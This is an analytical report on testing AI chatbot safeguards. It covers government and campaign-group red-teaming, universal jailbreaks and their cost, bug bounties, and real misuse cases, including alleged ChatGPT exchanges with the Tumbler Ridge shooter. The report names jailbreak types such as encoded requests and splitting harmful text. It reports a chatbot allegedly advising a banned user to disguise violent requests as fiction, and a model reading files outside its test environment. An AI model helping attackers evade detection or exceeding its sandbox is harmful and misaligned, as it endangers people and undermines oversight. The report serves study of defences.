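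Walsh explained the failures much as Anthropic did, saying that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". If a chatbot can't tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, a safeguard that depends on the stated purpose will always be vulnerable to lies. A developer can avoid the problem by refusing certain content whatever the purpose. Few legitimate users need bomb-making instructions from a consumer chatbot, so refusing to give them would do little harm. Refusing to give information about the electrical grid would do much more, because the same facts are useful to students, engineers and local officials. The explosives results are therefore harder to excuse as an unavoidable consequence of deception.

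Google replied that it continues to improve its products and that GAO had tested earlier models. It had responded the same way to CCDH's test. Neither reply contradicts what the testers found about the products at the time.

SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each model release. All four companies said they had strengthened their models or safeguards since the spring. GAO ran only one round of tests, so its results can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

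OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings and to "the work that remains". Its letter also gave the most specific figures. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and found three that fell short of its current policy expectations.

### Scoring each reply and judging the whole conversation

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT fell short in three of 325 replies, a failure rate of 0.9%, even though experienced investigators were trying to make it fail. By GAO's measure, ChatGPT failed its one test, because the investigators ended up with information that a person could use to carry out an attack. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI scored each reply and GAO judged everything the investigators had at the end.

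Walsh described a similar disagreement with a company that he did not name. When GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with the company, its representatives said that a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that GAO had obtained the information it wanted anyway. The number of prompts suggests that the company may have been OpenAI.

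A conversation can fail in two ways even when nearly all of its replies pass. In the first, a few bad replies contain everything that matters, as when an attacker receives 322 acceptable answers and three with the crucial instructions. Long conversations make this likely. If each reply had a 0.9% chance of a breach and the replies were independent, the chance of at least one breach over 325 replies would be about 95%.

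In the second, the user splits the plan into questions that look harmless, so no single reply is at fault. If a plan needs five pieces of information and the chatbot supplies each in an acceptable reply, a reviewer who scores each reply separately will record five passes even though the user has obtained the whole plan.

OpenAI's figure doesn't show which of these happened, and the remedies differ. If the three deficient replies contained the essential information, OpenAI could look for what they had in common and train the model to refuse similar requests. If the plan came mostly from the other 322, correcting those three would change very little, and OpenAI would need a safeguard that checks the whole conversation for what the user is assembling. The company already accepts that this kind of danger exists, since it tests its models on severe cases where the harm comes from the wider context.

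Scoring by reply is also misleading when a user is persistent. If a chatbot refuses a request ten times and then answers it in full, ten of its eleven replies pass, which is 91%. If it refuses a hundred times before giving the same answer, about 99% pass, even though the user gets the same information. Harmless messages also raise the score, because an attacker who makes small talk or asks ordinary questions to build up context adds acceptable replies to the total.

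The hundred refusals do have some value, because they slow the attacker down and give the company a hundred signs that something may be wrong with the account. A verdict on the whole conversation ignores this by counting a chatbot that complies at once and one that resists for hours as equal failures. The verdict also depends heavily on how long the tester is willing to continue. GAO allowed up to 24 working hours and CCDH allowed four messages, so a chatbot that behaved the same way in both tests could pass CCDH's and fail GAO's.

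Judging a conversation also takes more discretion than scoring a single reply. A reviewer has to decide how many harmless facts add up to a plan, and whether the user or the chatbot combined them. Someone who combines five unremarkable answers alone has used the chatbot much as they might use a library. In GAO's tests, the platforms proposed the method and the target themselves. The evidence for a failure is strongest in such cases, because the chatbot's replies contain the assembled plan.

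The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. A chatbot may break its policy in one reply without the conversation producing a usable plan, perhaps because the information is wrong or incomplete. Scoring by reply would count this as a failure, but GAO's definition of viability would not. Scoring by reply is better for finding and fixing particular faults, and it is easier to repeat. The outcome of the conversation matters more for judging whether an attacker would have obtained a usable plan, and the most useful figure to report with it is the number of messages or hours it took.

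OpenAI also graded its own product, and it applied its current policy to replies from the spring. The count of three could be higher than it would have been in the spring if OpenAI had since tightened the policy, or lower if it had relaxed it. GAO likewise applied its own definition of viability. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement, because publishing the conversations would also publish the plans. An independent reviewer with access to the full transcripts could score them by both standards and find out whether the three replies explain GAO's result.

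## Expert testing with the developer's cooperation

GAO could not always tell which safeguard had stopped its investigators, and Anthropic could not verify what GAO had found. When the developer cooperates, testers can see how the safeguards work and switch some of them off, and the company's engineers can reproduce each failure and fix it, sometimes before the model is released. But the developer also gains influence over what the testers examine and what readers learn about it.

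### What the developer provides

UK AISI and CAISI both tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and both companies described the work on 12 September. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of these filters, documents on their design, a record of known weaknesses and detailed rules on which requests Claude should refuse. It also supplied models at several levels of protection, from none to the full set. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help for UK AISI, including access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse.

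Anthropic's testers could also see the classifier's score, so they knew whether an attempt had failed narrowly or by a wide margin. By comparing a jailbroken reply with the answer from an unprotected version of the same model, they could tell whether the jailbreak had produced real information or a vague imitation of it.

Testers who switch off safeguards one at a time also need to test them together. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks work on a model with no filter, and the filter on its own misses 10 of the same 100. About two attacks will get past both if the model and the filter have unrelated weaknesses, but as many as ten could if the same disguises work against both.

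### One engagement, from scope to retest

UK AISI began working with OpenAI in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. It covered biological misuse as OpenAI's own policies define it, so both sides had the same standard for judging replies, which OpenAI and GAO later lacked. Using OpenAI's definition also meant that the testers were checking how well the safeguards enforced the policy, not whether the policy was strict enough.

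The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) explains that the harmful processes of most concern take many exchanges with a model. An attacker therefore needs a method that keeps working beyond a single reply.

UK AISI's team included specialists in attacking AI systems and experts in biosecurity. They attacked prototypes of the safeguards by hand and with automated tools. OpenAI turned off account bans for the team so that testers could spend their time finding weaknesses instead of opening new accounts.

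The UK AISI team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, roughly one a week. OpenAI sorted them, then changed the product's engineering, corrected how its systems enforced policy, and trained its classifiers further. Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Better classifier training would probably not have fixed these. The team found them because it tested the complete product as well as the model's individual replies.

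After each round of changes, UK AISI tested the system again, sometimes on a configuration OpenAI had built in response to the previous results. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found and tested its monitoring system on them. UK AISI's new attempts were the better check, because OpenAI could not have prepared for them specifically.

By the end of the engagement, UK AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that these flags would probably expose a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible, but the engagement did not test it because bans were turned off. OpenAI does not say when it made each fix or how many reports remained open, so it is unclear how much of the improvement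 was in place when GPT-5 was released to the public.

### What the institutes found and what the companies fixed

The table lists the main weaknesses that the two companies described, by general type.

| Company | Type of weakness | Company's response | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hidden instructions that misled the classifiers | Patched | No date given |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that disguised the exchange | Redesigned the safeguards | No date given |
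| Anthropic | Encoded requests | Improved detection | No date given |
| Anthropic | Harmful text broken up within harmless text | Improved the filters | No date given |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Improvements under way | As of September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system | Strengthened the monitors | During the work that began in May 2025 |
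| OpenAI | Gaps in moderation caused by configuration | Changed the configuration | During the same work |
| OpenAI | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Fixed | Within one business day |

Anthropic's redesign was the most ambitious of these responses. The company decided that the jailbreak had exposed a structural weakness in its safeguards, and changed their structure to address the whole class of attack. A patch blocks the reported attack but may leave similar ones working. Neither company reported how its changes affected false refusals.

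Anthropic's testers found weaknesses both before and after release, in models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company does not say which weaknesses were found before release, so readers cannot tell how many failures never reached the public.

OpenAI's fastest repair, which took one day, fixed a security problem in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to the agent and then attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI later combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The user would have been the victim, so this was a security failure rather than a refusal failure. Security flaws like these are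 often easier to fix because engineers can find and replace the faulty part. When a model gives harmful help, there may be no single part to replace, so the one-day repair is a poor guide to how quickly a company can correct a refusal failure.

Both governments endorse the companies' accounts. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, refers to "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI says one of its two purposes in this work is to help developers strengthen their systems. Both agencies refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Their support makes it unlikely that the companies invented the improvements, but the companies chose which findings to describe.

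### The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so counting successes cannot show whether safeguards are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, instead compares how long jailbreaking took an expert. The time needed to get answers to biological misuse requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart.

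The two times measure different tasks, because the tester found and applied an already public attack on the earlier model but had to invent one for the later model. Some of the increase may therefore have come from blocking methods that anyone could look up. Blocking them is still useful because a beginner would probably try them first, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop an attack like the tester's. Once the testers had a working jailbreak, though, it performed about as well on the later model as on the earlier one.

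Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Jailbreak times for recent models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI found gaps even within a single category, where some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. These differences help reconcile the institute's encouraging trend with GAO's results from 2026, because a company can greatly improve its safeguards against biological weapons while its chatbot remains much easier to manipulate on bombs or the electrical grid.

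Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate classifiers and special training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. UK AISI checked this with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. If that holds more widely, a developer can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

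In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure, because software can do some of the searching. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also from 2026, instead estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own automated tools. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

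In FAR.AI's tests, published in July, developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Developing an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000, or at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

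The $14,000 figure describes a search that failed, so the real cost could be much higher, or lower for someone with better methods. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Apparently responding to this ranking, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a reasonable objection to treating the ranking as a measure of danger, but it doesn't explain why the same tools cost so much more to use successfully against two competitors.

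### Why a longer search is not a guarantee

An attacker can find a jailbreak well before the average search time. If an expert takes 7 hours on average and the chance of success is the same at every moment, the probability of finding a jailbreak within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/7). One expert has about a 13% chance in the first hour. If ten experts work separately for an hour each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. Real searches don't fit this model exactly because people learn as they go and often try the same ideas.

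A universal jailbreak can also be reused. If an expert spends 7 hours finding one and a thousand people use it before the developer notices, the search took about 25 seconds of expert time per user. How quickly the developer detects and blocks a shared method may then matter more than how long it took to find. Attackers can also choose the least protected product that is capable enough for their purpose, so strong safeguards at one company give limited protection if another company's model can provide the same help.

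Making attackers work harder is most useful when someone is monitoring their attempts, as the many flags that UK AISI set off at OpenAI suggest. But this protection depends on a fast response. GAO's investigators got what they wanted before any suspension stopped them.

Even a temporary delay can be worthwhile, because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders can foresee a dangerous capability and when attackers can easily use it. Open-weight models limit the length of this buffer, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI cites outside estimates that these models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap applies to a particular dangerous capability, even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep that capability from the public for only about that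 long.

Davies expects attackers to keep improving as well. Over two years, each advance by defenders led UK AISI's team to develop more sophisticated attacks. Davies concluded that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

### Testing before release in 2026

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 is a good case for judging how far a clean pre-release test can be relied on. The product passes sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifiers itself and then ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults. SecurityWeek reports that participants put in more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A separate group of outside experts also found no critical way past the safeguards.

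If participants found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours of searching without success would rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about one per 330 hours. That figure isn't comparable with UK AISI's 7 hours, because UK AISI measured the time of skilled specialists, many of whom had inside help, while bounty hunters vary in skill and may repeat each other's work. Anthropic values bounties mainly for the number and variety of reports they produce, and relies on expert teams to find subtler weaknesses.

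The classifiers seemed to achieve this without blocking a large share of ordinary use. In early data, at least 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker model. Most of the sessions that did trigger it were probably harmless, but a fallback disrupts those users less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer.

SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. A reported bypass then prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic did not restore the product until 1 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the technique gave access only to routine defensive cybersecurity work, which the classifiers block as a precaution. It found that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass was real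 but gave attackers little new capability.

The bounty result and the later bypass can both be genuine, because bounty participants were looking for a method that would work on most dangerous requests, while the report described a way to get one borderline kind of help. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies to one known technique and gives little information about others.

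The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it developed with partner organisations, and a list of the cyber harms that its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. The list is particularly useful to outside testers, who can now tell whether they have found a fault or a request that Anthropic chose to allow. But developers who write their own scale could find it easier to dismiss an embarrassing finding as minor, so the scale would be more credible if someone else applied it.

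OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share of requests that the model did not refuse by almost four-fifths. OpenAI considers Astra more robust because of these results and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing in which it fixed the problems testers found. It also repeats old attacks to check that earlier fixes still work.

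Training on outside testers' findings is good practice, but as with published prompt sets, part of the improvement may be limited to attacks like those the developer has already seen. OpenAI could measure this by withholding some findings from training and reporting the refusal rate on those separately.

### Expert tests that do not measure refusals

Experts spend many of the hours reported in developers' safety documents on questions other than refusal failures. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos is more permissive, and organisations must apply for access.

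*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the models' system card, quotes an account of an exercise in which experts used Mythos on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results help show how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how often the safeguards fail. A reader who sees "expert testing" in a system card could easily confuse the two.

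Government testers have also turned to the behaviour of the models themselves. Mowshowitz's review, which follows the card's chapters, places UK AISI's work on the 5.2 models under alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) rather than safeguards. Of the seven posts dated 2026 on the institute's own list of red-team publications, only the February announcement is about jailbreaks. The others mostly deal with models that cheat, sabotage work or take actions nobody approved, and with the systems that monitor them. In one example from Anthropic, an outside partner saw the previous version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Such work is important, but it leaves less public evidence on whether the newest chatbots refuse dangerous requests.

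### How independent the testers are

A government institute needs the developer's permission, though not its money. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of testing before release for the first time. The exclusion was not permanent, since the institute's work appears again in the card for the 5.2 models two months later, but it shows that a company can decide for each model whether its most experienced outside testers take part. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 widened the range of developers whose models it could test, but an agreement alone is not evidence that anyone has examined a product's refusals.

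Cooperation also affects what the public learns. UK AISI does not name the models in its comparison of 10 minutes and 7 hours, and says it does not aim to compare particular developers, so customers can't use its results to avoid the weaker product. FAR.AI named all four models it ranked. Anonymity may be a condition of continued access, and that access has led to real repairs, but anonymity also removes the commercial pressure that a public ranking puts on the lowest-ranked company.

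Testers' incentives depend on how they are paid. A bounty pays people for finding failures, so they have good reason to look hard and to argue that what they find is serious. But the company sets the rules and judges the entries, and an important finding outside the rules may earn nothing. A consultant on a fixed fee is paid whatever the result and may hope for another contract. This concern applies to Accenture's tests of safeguards at Anthropic.

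The length of a test can matter as much as who pays for it. Under the same assumption of a steady chance of success, an expert with 16 working hours would have about a 90% chance of finding a jailbreak that takes 7 hours on average. If stronger safeguards raised the average to 70 hours, the chance would fall to about 20%, so about four out of five such tests would miss a universal jailbreak that an attacker with two free weeks might well find. As safeguards improve, testers need more time for a clean result to be informative, and the pace of new releases makes that time harder to get.

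## Records of real misuse

Testers only pretend to want violence, so their results don't show whether people who do want it get similar replies. Court filings, police statements and company reports offer some evidence from real cases. These sources can show that a kind of failure happens outside tests, but not how often, because someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses to help will rarely appear in a court record.

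### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then attacked the local secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The company tried to keep her ChatGPT logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, the company had refused to share them with the government. After a federal judge allowed the details to be made public, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 8 December that quotes from the conversations. OpenAI disputes how the plaintiffs portray them.

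The complaint alleges that she discussed fantasies of mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year. Johnson reports that in spring 2025 she told the chatbot she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought (*'Barbie with a body count'*, 2026). She also said she had access to firearms, and she discussed places she might attack. These are far plainer signs of intent than the hints in CCDH's scripts.

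ChatGPT's alleged replies to the school shooter were inconsistent. It told her that dark thoughts without intent to act were common, although she rejected that description of herself. In another exchange, it said she had moved from fantasy towards reality and that this was dangerous. When she raised an attack on a shopping mall, it said it was taking her seriously and would not turn her in. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) also reports allegations that ChatGPT advised her on firearms, helped her fix a problem with equipment she is believed to have used, and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about the timing of school shootings.

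If the quotations are accurate, giving the practical advice was a clear refusal failure. The violent stories that ChatGPT wrote for her, with her as the killer, are harder to classify. Developers allow violent fiction, so the failure would be that ChatGPT did not connect the stories with what she had said about herself. The reply that named the danger suggests that the model could make this connection and still continue. CCDH found a milder form of this problem in Claude, which sometimes discouraged violence but gave help in the same reply.

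OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the complaints quote selectively, and that the complete record of "the quoted conversation" shows ChatGPT refusing to engage and urging the shooter to get help, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). Even if that is true of one conversation, it could be false of others. OpenAI also argues that none of the shooter's messages mentioned the school or the plaintiffs, which matters for whether the company could have foreseen the attack, but much less for whether the replies were safe.

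O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the attacker's account for human review and that OpenAI banned it in June 2025. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it has a system for spotting banned users who return. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT on the second account about the ban, and it advised her to disguise violent requests as fiction to avoid detection by OpenAI.

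Most tests would miss a failure like this, because benchmarks of single messages don't include banned users, and OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI's testers.

### Attacks in Finland and Florida

A boy of 16 attacked three girls with a knife at their school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. The girls, all aged 14, survived. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* records a claim, in a manifesto attributed to him, that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. A court later convicted him of three counts of attempted murder, as Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* reports, although a psychiatric evaluation had found he was not criminally responsible.

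Police said he used AI to make hundreds of searches before the attack, on subjects including human anatomy, mass killings, police procedures and concealing evidence. The searches don't establish what he was told, because a chatbot might well explain anatomy to a teenager but refuse to explain how to hide evidence. The number of searches does suggest that no safeguard cut him off early, unless he moved between accounts or services.

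In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Uthmeier, the accused man's chat logs show he asked ChatGPT for advice on a gun and ammunition, and on when he would encounter more people on campus. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

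OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT answered the user but told the Washington Examiner that it merely "provided factual responses", as *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* reports. In a separate civil case, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI says it identified an account believed to be his after it learned of the shooting and then gave the information to police, so account enforcement apparently came too late to help.

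Whether these answers were refusal failures depends on what else he had written. If he asked about guns on one day and the campus on another, without giving a reason, ChatGPT was in the same position as a chatbot given only the last two messages of a CCDH script. If he had already talked about killing people, the failure is as clear as the worst of those alleged in Tumbler Ridge. Uthmeier's summary fits either case. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* notes that prosecutors in the criminal case have been more cautious than Uthmeier about discussing the records before trial.

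### Misuse that companies find themselves

Developers also publish cases they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

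The cyber cases are strong evidence that real attackers get substantial help. A French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some including people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly fifty organisations. In most of the cyber operations, the AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Such an operation is a refusal failure lasting days or months. It may be hard to detect by checking one request at a time, because much of the work resembles ordinary programming or authorised security testing.

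The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in only one of these cases, which involved distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The stronger safeguards on those models may be the reason. But Fable was off the market for part of the period, and the company can report only the misuse it notices.

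Misuse is harder to notice when the attacker uses a stolen access key, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The activist's campaign ran for a month on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and another attacker used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker only until they find another one.

Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. This figure can't be turned into a failure rate, because an account may be banned whether Claude refused every request or helped with a successful attack, and because the total excludes undetected accounts. About 92 accounts would have escaped detection if the 832 were nine-tenths of all those misused in this way, and about 7,500 if they were one-tenth.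 Counts of refused and answered requests from the banned accounts would be more useful for judging Claude's refusals.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI reports on operations it has disrupted, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A company has good reasons to publicise a case that ended in a ban, but strong legal reasons to keep quiet about one that ended in a shooting. The Tumbler Ridge conversations became public through litigation, in which the plaintiffs have an incentive to quote the worst replies.

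### Would a search engine have given the same help?

GAO accepted that the information its investigators obtained was not new, and OpenAI's defence in Florida relies on a similar point. If an attacker could have found a fact through an ordinary search, a refusal might have delayed him by only a few minutes. On this view, a chatbot adds little risk when it repeats public information, even if the conversation looks alarming afterwards.

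The opposing view is that finding facts is often the easy part. A chatbot can select the relevant ones, fit them to a person's circumstances and explain whatever they don't understand. A patient and capable attacker could do this alone, but an impatient or confused one might give up.

The public-information view fits the Tumbler Ridge allegations poorly because the chatbot's replies could do harm through encouragement, even if the facts in them were available elsewhere. The chatbot allegedly wrote stories about its user committing murder and reassured her that it wouldn't call the police, which a search engine doesn't do. The attacker may also have had encouragement from a person, so even a chatbot that refused every request might not have changed the outcome. ABC News reports that US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the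 attacker for months, gave advice and agreed to livestream the attack.

The evidence of added capability is better for cyberattacks. Anthropic judges the effect of AI by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic believes that several of the campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. It had no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, but its estimate is plausible because Claude was doing the work as well as explaining it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a shooting or a stabbing, which a person still has to carry out.

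An experiment could test which of the two views is right about planning. Researchers would give every participant, all beginners, a search engine and give a randomly chosen half a chatbot as well. Both groups would do a harmless task that required similar research and organisation, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which tools each person had used. If providing public information adds little risk, both groups should produce plans of similar quality in similar time. If tailored synthesis matters, the chatbot group should do better, with the widest gap among the least experienced. With about 93 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 50%. Such a trial is affordable, but it would not measure the effect of encouragement.

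Investigators could also compare an attacker's browsing history with his chat logs. The public-information view would gain support if he had found the same facts before asking, or by searching soon after a refusal. Evidence that he was stuck until the chatbot solved a problem, and that he then followed its advice, would count heavily against it.

### Suspending users and telling the police

A developer may have days or weeks to respond to a test finding by changing the model or a filter. When it discovers a dangerous user, it has to decide what to do about that person, sometimes within hours. Suspending the account is the quickest step, but the person can open another account or use another company's chatbot, where the first company can no longer see what they write. Telling the police may prevent an attack, but it exposes a private conversation that might have been fantasy or fiction.

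OpenAI's reviewers considered a police referral in June 2025. O'Leary writes that they did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for one. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack. The plaintiffs allege instead that OpenAI's threat specialists urged the company to tell the police, and that its leaders refused because the logs would have exposed it to liability. Reviewers may simply have disagreed about the threshold, and only internal records from June 2025 are likely to show the company's motive.

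British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call would certainly have given the police a chance to prevent it. According to the complaint, the shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the police could probably have found her. It is much less certain that, eight months before the attack, they would have had grounds to do more than talk to her.

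OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In the Florida civil case, however, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone.

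A lower threshold leads to more reports about harmless people, an effect that can't be seen from the Tumbler Ridge case alone. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year and ten belong to people who will carry out an attack. A strict rule might refer five of those ten to the police along with 50 harmless users, while a looser rule might refer nine along with 1,000 harmless users. Each additional attacker reported would mean about 240 more reports about harmless people, including novelists, people in distress and perhaps a few undercover testers. The looser rule may be worth adopting if the police respond with a careful visit, but less so if they arrive with guns drawn.

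The real numbers could be better or worse than these. OpenAI has promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about its referrals. The most useful figures would be how many accounts its staff review, how many they report, and how often the police find a genuine threat.

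## How findings are published and passed to developers

Testers who get a dangerous reply from a chatbot must decide whom to tell, how quickly, and how much of the reply to publish. They usually notify the developer privately, allow time for a response, redact the dangerous parts and then publish. Testers differ widely in how long they spend on each step, and some skip steps.

### Routes from discovery to release

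The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released its report five to eight months after its tests. The report is dated 33 days before its release and contains the companies' letters, so the companies knew about the findings at least a month before the public did.

GAO and Senator Hassan prepared the release for the press. The stories by Mascaro and ABC News both appeared at about 5 a.m. Washington time, so reporters had probably seen the report in advance. Hassan held a conference call with journalists, and GAO published its 12-minute video interview with Walsh the same day.

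Campaign groups have more reason to name products and quote replies, because public pressure is their main way to change a company's behaviour. CCDH's report came out three months after the last test and listed each product by name with its failure rate. CNN sent the companies its findings.

Academics usually describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and some publish every prompt, as the makers of HarmBench did. They generally have no duty to warn the developer first, and those who want to may not know how. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who found flaws affecting several developers, asked where to report them, and were often told they would have to fill in several different forms. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

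Testers who work with a developer notify it of failures sooner than other testers do, but they give the public less detail. UK AISI sent OpenAI a report roughly every week, and OpenAI later published a summary of the types of weakness. Some contracts also let the developer redact what testers publish.

Some findings may never reach the developer. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites WIRED's report that Meta sent more than 45,000 prompts to rivals' chatbots, without the rivals' knowledge, in one round of testing in August 2025. Many of the prompts were written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this responsible, industry-standard safety testing, but the documents WIRED reviewed don't show what it did with the data.

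### What a transcript gives away

A full transcript is the best evidence of a refusal failure because other testers can repeat the conversation and readers can judge whether the reply was harmful. But it may contain both dangerous information and the method that obtained it. Delaying publication until the developer has blocked the method reduces the damage from revealing it, though the method may still work on other products. Instructions for a bomb, however, will be just as useful in ten years, so a delay doesn't make them safer to publish.

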